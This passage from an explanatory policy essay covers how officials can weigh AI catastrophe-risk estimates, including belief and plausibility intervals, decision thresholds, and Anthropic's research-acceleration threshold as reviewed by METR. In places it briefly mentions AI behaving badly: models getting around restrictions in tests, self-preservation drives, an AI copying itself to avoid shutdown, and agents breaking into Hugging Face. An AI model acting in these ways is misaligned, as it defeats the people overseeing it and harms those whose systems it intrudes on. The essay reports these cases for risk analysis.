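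The duty to justify holds up better than the rest of the argument, but people will disagree about who bears it. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, and the operator of a nuclear reactor must likewise show that the reactor is safe. Someone who sees AI developers the same way will say that they are the ones imposing a risk on other people. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to reduce the risk to the level people accept from reactors. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle also has less force when a government is deciding whether to buy an AI system for its own tax office, because refusing to buy takes away nobody's freedom.

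Another commenter on their essay raised a problem that may be more awkward for forecasters. An official needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, and a p(doom) doesn't include that. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action, but people build AI, so a forecaster has to assume something about what companies and governments will do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. That figure is useful to a minister only alongside Greenblatt's estimate of the risk without those measures.

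### Why AI experts disagree

Officials who wait for the experts to agree could be waiting a long time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning. Their answers fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Respondents who held one belief tended to hold the others in its group, and to share a view on how soon anyone should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

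Many respondents didn't know the ideas behind the warnings. Only 21% had fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems would tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their main goal. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Of those who knew a lot about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

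Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. It may, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. People can also know a term without having weighed the argument.

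Reading more made little difference in the short run. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and a vivid warning had much the same effect as the article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. About one in ten of the people Field emailed took part.

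Field's survey supports both sides of the argument about discounting. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates mostly reflect what people believed when they joined the debate, and the two groups in the survey fit that. But the survey also shows that "many AI experts think the risk is exaggerated" is weak evidence for a low figure, because some of those experts have not looked at the case for a high one.

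### Belief and plausibility

Narayanan and Kapoor would not use a number, while *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using two. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), borrows the method from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics.

If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, then at least one side has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If someone insisted on a probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

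To apply this to AI, an expert divides a total of 1 between the evidence that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), the evidence that it won't (*N*) and an uncommitted remainder for what nobody knows. Then

belief = *C*

plausibility = 1 − *N*

probability = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Suppose a panel gives 0.1 to the evidence for harm, such as tests in which models got around restrictions, and 0.4 to the evidence against, such as safeguards that have worked. It leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Belief is 0.1 and plausibility is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, so the panel reports an interval from 0.1 to 0.6. Counting only the committed weight, the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. Panels that leave very different amounts uncommitted can get the same 20%.

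| Evidence for | Evidence against | Uncommitted | Belief to plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 to 0.996 | 20% |

In the top row, the panel knows everything it needs to, and only chance makes the outcome uncertain. In the bottom row, it knows almost nothing, so its 20% is hardly a finding. Analytic confidence is meant to convey this difference, but a label such as "low confidence" doesn't show how much evidence there is on each side.

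*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* discusses a practical reason for engineers who track satellites to distinguish ignorance from probability. Suppose two satellites seem to be heading for the same point and will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other. If the tracking error is up to 20 metres either way, and every error in that range is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 50%. If the error is up to 2,000 metres, the chance is 0.5%, so worse tracking makes the satellites look a hundred times safer. The low figure is defensible, because two satellites on largely unknown paths will usually miss, but it isn't proof that they will. Similarly, someone who knows little about AI might honestly give a low probability of catastrophe, and an official should not confuse that with a low probability from someone who has investigated the risk.

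An interval from 0.1 to 0.6 would be harder to dismiss than "20%" in one respect. The usual complaint is that the forecaster is hiding how little anyone knows, but here the 0.5 gap between the two numbers explicitly represents ignorance. A minister who quotes only the 0.1 also makes an identifiable mistake, because 0.1 counts only the evidence for harm and quoting it alone treats everything unknown as safe. Quoting the low end of an ordinary range is just as convenient but harder to call wrong.

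Lohn's format gives separate figures for belief and plausibility, so a politician could say "The experts have only 10% belief in this" and a campaigner could reply that catastrophe is "60% plausible". Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may look alarming and prompt stronger action. He counts it as an advantage that "belief" and "plausibility" are everyday words, but readers kept misreading the IPCC's "likely", which is also an everyday word. He didn't test the format on readers.

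The interval alone also doesn't determine whether to act. Suppose the safeguard against a £50 billion loss costs £15 billion, so it is worth buying only if the probability of harm is above 30%. Lohn's formula gives 20%, so the government would not buy it. If an analyst instead split the uncommitted half evenly between harm and safety, the probability would be 0.1 + 0.25, or 35%, and the government would buy it.

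The results can vary even more when an analyst combines several experts. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% confident in catastrophe and the other 20%. If the remainder is ignorance, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another rule, which treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. A reader who prefers a particular answer could pick the assumption and rule that come closest to it. Lohn admits that the different rules are an important shortcoming, and that his numbers, like probabilities, are an attempt to quantify the unknowable.

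His method is probably most useful for finding out what people disagree about. He cites a study in which a worried group put extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. In principle, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics assigned 0.4995 to the evidence against it and the worried group only 0.0015. They would then disagree about how good the reasons for reassurance are, which is more productive to discuss than whose number is made up. An official can start that discussion by asking each adviser to rate the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately.

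### Would the same objection apply to good news?

An objection to a method applies to every answer the method produces. So a practical way to tell warranted discounting from motivated reasoning is to ask whether the reader would raise the same objection to a reassuring estimate made the same way.

In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer, the lower estimate assumes no further progress on making AI safe. Both figures are one informed person's judgement, with no reference class or tested theory behind them. An official who dismissed the first estimate for that reason should dismiss the second too. If the official instead quotes the second as good news, the objection to the first was really to its answer.

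The test also applies to people who think the danger is high. Someone who dismisses the superforecasters' 0.38% on the grounds that the forecasters don't understand AI should say whether they would have dismissed 38% from the same people. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post by a writer who worries about extinction from AI, describes arguing with critics on the other side who reject such probabilities as meaningless but accept equally rough ones about everyday events. It suggests that campaigners give up the term because the figures are so easy to dismiss.

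Some people who call every estimate of AI risk a guess still rank that risk against others. Scribner reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has called any p(doom) a wild guess, but has also said it is much lower than the chance of a nuclear holocaust. He could defend the ranking by pointing out that nuclear weapons exist and superintelligent AI doesn't. But that is an argument about probability, so by making it he would accept that people can argue about the probability of AI catastrophe without data.

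Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly consistent in how they discount estimates. They advise officials not to take any of the tournament's medians too seriously, including the low ones. They are harder on high estimates than on low ones, but they acknowledge this and explain that governments use the high ones to justify restrictions. A person can consistently want more proof before restricting others than before leaving them alone. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for acting, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. Someone who holds this principle should also apply it to restrictions they favour.

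Failing the test doesn't prove wishful thinking, because prior beliefs can also lead someone to fail it. An official who has good grounds for thinking the risk tiny may take a 20% estimate as evidence that the panel is unreliable. That official's objection is that the number is too high, not that such numbers are meaningless, and the official should be able to give those grounds.

The test also misses people who never object because they avoid the subject. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about it, because he might have to face duties he would rather avoid. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.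 Years earlier he had left Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* unread after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

Before he read up on the risk, Gowers relied on what he calls layer-1 arguments, which occur to people when they first think about a subject and have well-known replies. He remains very uncertain about the risk. His reluctance didn't make his early arguments wrong, but it helps to explain why he hadn't looked for the replies. So it is worth asking a sceptical official how the other side would reply, since someone who has discounted an estimate on its merits will usually know.

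## Agreeing beforehand what an estimate would change

A minister who receives an estimate of 10% can decide afterwards that the government should act only above 15%. That is harder if the minister said, before anyone produced a figure, what the government would do at 1%, 5% or 20%. The minister can still reject the estimate, but can't quietly change the threshold for acting.

### The decision threshold

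Earlier examples involved a safeguard that prevents the whole loss, so the threshold was simply the cost divided by the loss. Most real measures remove only part of a risk. Let *p* be the probability of the loss, *L* its size, *C* the cost of the measure and *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the government pays *C* and still faces an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The measure is worth its cost if

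*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*

which simplifies to

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a $500 billion loss. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 2/(0.2 × 500), or 2%. If forecasters then report a range of 5% to 20%, the measure is worth its cost at every value in the range. If they report 1% to 20%, a reader can still pick a value below the threshold. To defend that choice, a reader who thinks the true figure is either 1% or 20% would have to consider 1% more than 18 times as likely as 20%, because otherwise the weighted average is at least 2%.

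A department could write the agreement down in a few lines:

> We will fund the measure if the panel's average estimate for the next ten years is above 2%. We will not fund it if the average is below 1%. If the average is from 1% to 2%, we will pay for six more months of testing and then decide.

This also divides the work sensibly. Ministers decide how bad the loss would be and what they can afford, engineers judge how much of the risk the measure would remove, and forecasters supply the probability. A minister who dislikes the result may still dispute the engineers' figure. If the measure removes a fiftieth of the risk instead of a fifth, the threshold rises to 20%. In the example, an estimate of "5% to 20%" justifies the measure only if it removes at least 8% of the risk, so everyone should also agree on how much it would remove before the estimate arrives.

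Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show what a measure would change, and they recommend asking conditional questions. For example, forecasters might put the risk of a $500 billion loss at 10% without a measure and 8% with it. The measure would then reduce the expected loss by $10 billion and would cost $2 billion.

The formula leaves out several things an official may reasonably care about. A measure that also prevents ordinary cyberattacks has a lower net cost, and one that drives developers abroad may remove less risk than it seems. A government that can't absorb a $500 billion loss may want to act below 2%, just as people pay more than the expected loss to insure their houses.

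### When the loss has no agreed size

There is no agreed value for *L*, the loss, in the case of human extinction. If the same $2 billion measure removed a fifth of the risk of extinction, its threshold would vary widely depending on how an official valued that loss.

| Basis for valuing the loss | Size of the loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster in the example above | $500 billion | 2% |
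| Roughly a year of world output | $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion lives at $1 million each | $8,000 trillion | 1 in 800,000 |

If the official also counts everyone who would never be born, the threshold is practically zero, and the formula justifies almost any expense against almost any risk. Few people accept that conclusion, and they have some reason not to. Anybody can invent a catastrophe and give it a tiny probability, and no forecaster can tell a risk of 1 in 800,000 from one of 1 in 8 million. An official who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by choosing the valuation, without changing the estimate.

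An official who would refuse the $2 billion measure even at a 1% risk of extinction is implying that extinction would cost less than $1 trillion, since $2 billion / (0.2 × 0.01) is $1 trillion. Almost nobody believes that, so the official probably doubts the 1% or doubts that the measure would remove a fifth of the risk, and can now say which.

The size of the loss also cancels out when a government compares measures against the same outcome. Suppose $2 billion would buy either an AI safeguard that removes a fifth of a 5% risk of extinction, or pandemic defences that remove half of a 0.5% risk. The safeguard lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point and the defences lower it by 0.25, so the safeguard is four times as effective however large the loss. The comparison doesn't determine how much the government should spend in total.

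### Does committing first reduce bias?

The experiments on this are mainly about hiring. In 2004 Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the candidates' sex wasn't given, 76% chose the more educated one. When the more educated candidate was a man, 75% chose him, but when the more educated candidate was a woman, only 43% chose her. Participants could justify either choice, because education and experience are both respectable reasons for hiring someone.

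In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people judged a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. They tended to value whichever qualities the man had, whether formal education or street experience. When they committed to how important each quality was before learning the applicant's sex, the man's advantage disappeared.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a related method, in which people imagine the unwelcome result instead of committing in advance. They gave people with strong views on capital punishment two studies to evaluate. Telling them to be fair did little to reduce bias, but they were less biased when told to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. An official can apply the same test to a reassuring estimate of AI risk.

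Medical research provides larger numbers, though not from an experiment. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the American heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome before collecting data, 2 (8%) did. A researcher who has named the outcome in advance can't search through a dozen others for one that improved. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because standard treatments had also improved, leaving new ones less room to show a benefit.

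Together, these studies are decent evidence that people bend criteria less when they have fixed them in advance. None of them tested officials waiting for a risk estimate, and they are not enough to predict how large the effect would be for such officials. The participants in the hiring experiments also could not go back and rewrite their criteria, whereas governments and companies usually can.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

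When people can't agree on a probability or a loss, they can tie the response to an event they can observe. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Such triggers need careful wording. If "multiweek" means 120 hours of skilled work and a 50% success rate is enough, METR's trend would reach the threshold about eight months after its November 2026 figures. If officials require 90% success, reaching it would take longer, and someone who wants to wait could insist on 90% as the date approached.

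Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to stop training if AI reached a threshold, unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. According to Semafor, the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because executives saw no sense in binding it while competitors pressed ahead. The current policy still has thresholds, but the responses to them are more flexible.

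One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, as long as automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

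Anthropic defines "double" as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, the combined gain is 9-fold, and doubling the rate would mean about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts informal polls, collected by METR, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the threshold had been about productivity, that loose evidence would have put the company far past it.

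According to Anthropic (2026), the wording in force in February could have meant either, and the company clarified it in April. In July it revised the threshold again, to exclude cases where AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors offset the gain and overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes are defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch a process that feeds on itself. But the company wrote the definition, interpreted it and narrowed it within months of having to apply it.

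Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any leading developer to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to treat it as though it had crossed. He would still like companies to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a commitment means little otherwise.

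### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 risk report applied the new definition. Its public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

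From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but a legislator who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" may imagine 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but said the company might plausibly have crossed its early warning threshold by then. Even so, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed at that point.

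METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

By autumn the measurements still didn't show which side of the threshold the company was on. In METR's main analysis, a composite of benchmark scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A threshold of 2 falls inside both ranges, just as the 2% threshold fell inside "1% to 20%". More benchmark scores might narrow the range, but the faster research would already have happened by the time they arrived.

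METR also judged that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, about 80% by its subjective estimate. The day after METR published, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The argument depends on treating METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, as equivalent to the one in Anthropic's policy. Brinsa points out that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

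### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In a filing of 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner observes that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

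Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. A company that waited for proof would get it too late for the decision to matter. Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR could check past scores. The filing gives no figure for the expected acceleration, no date and no list of the models in question, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material it had METR leave out. A sceptical senator could call the declaration a guess, or a boast to investors. Someone more worried could suspect the company had crossed the line months earlier. Anthropic could answer both by publishing its expected rate with a range, even if it kept the evidence private.

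The declaration goes at least partly against Mowshowitz's prediction, because the company announced an uncomfortable result when it could have reworded the threshold a third time.

It is less clear what the threshold changes. Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, near-complete logging of its critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better attempts to break its own safeguards. These are useful, but none of them stops training. The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development as needed in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, and it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In the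 most likely case, several companies have similar capabilities and not all of them are careful. The policy leaves the decision open in that case, although Anthropic reserves the right to pause anyway.

Anthropic has also promised to obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and heavy redactions would stop readers from judging the report's conclusions. That promise refers to models, while the November declaration refers to the company's rate of progress, so it is unclear whether Anthropic thinks the promise now applies. In its filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

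A government can avoid some of this by having someone else decide whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. METR's reviews are a partial version of this, since METR decides its own conclusions but Anthropic decides which evidence the public may see.

### Looking for events that would move both sides

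People who disagree about AI risk could also agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people, in a project it called an adversarial collaboration. The "concerned" participants were all specialists in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. They were asked to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

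The two groups began with the medians that Lohn quotes, 25% and 0.1%, and moved to 20% and 0.12% after weeks of discussion. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about 1 point.

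Such questions are hard to find for a mathematical reason. If both sides think an event equally likely and each updates consistently, the expected gap between them is the same before and after they learn whether the event happened. The gap may shrink if the event happens, but on average that is offset by growth if it doesn't. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides predict different answers and would change their estimates based on the answer. The small gain suggests that the sides expected fairly similar things by 2030, or wouldn't have changed their estimates much because of the differences.

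The remaining disagreement matters less to a decision-maker than the gap between 20% and 0.12% suggests. If the threshold for acting is 2%, the two sides give opposite advice. But the $2 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk would be worth buying even at the sceptics' 0.12% if the catastrophe would cost more than about $8.3 trillion. Most people would put the cost of human extinction far above that. The sides would still disagree about expensive measures, such as halting AI development, and about whether any given measure would work.

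The two groups were also closer when asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, which included major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result. A sceptical adviser's low figure for 2100 may therefore reflect a belief that dangerous AI is far off, rather than a belief that AI is safe. An official should ask which, because evidence of faster progress ought to worry an adviser who thinks dangerous AI is far off more than one who thinks AI will always be controllable.

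The study came out in March 2024. The 2025 journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), presents it as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration. Some of the evidence the participants were looking for has since appeared. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed some of the relevant abilities, but whether they satisfy the question about copying, resources and shutdown depends on its exact criteria, some of which are much harder to meet than others. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also bears on how soon dangerous systems could arrive. It would be worth asking the same 22 people for new estimates, since each of them recorded in 2023 how they expected to respond to particular events.

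Some of those recorded responses are surprising. The participants considered a series of escalating "warning shots", in which AI kills many people or does great damage without ending civilisation. The concerned group gave a lower probability of existential catastrophe if these events happened, mostly because they expected society to react. Their estimate therefore depended on what governments would do next. A minister who promises to act after a serious incident, and has said exactly how, gives these forecasters something definite to include in their estimates. If the incident happens and the minister does nothing, the forecasters should raise their estimates.
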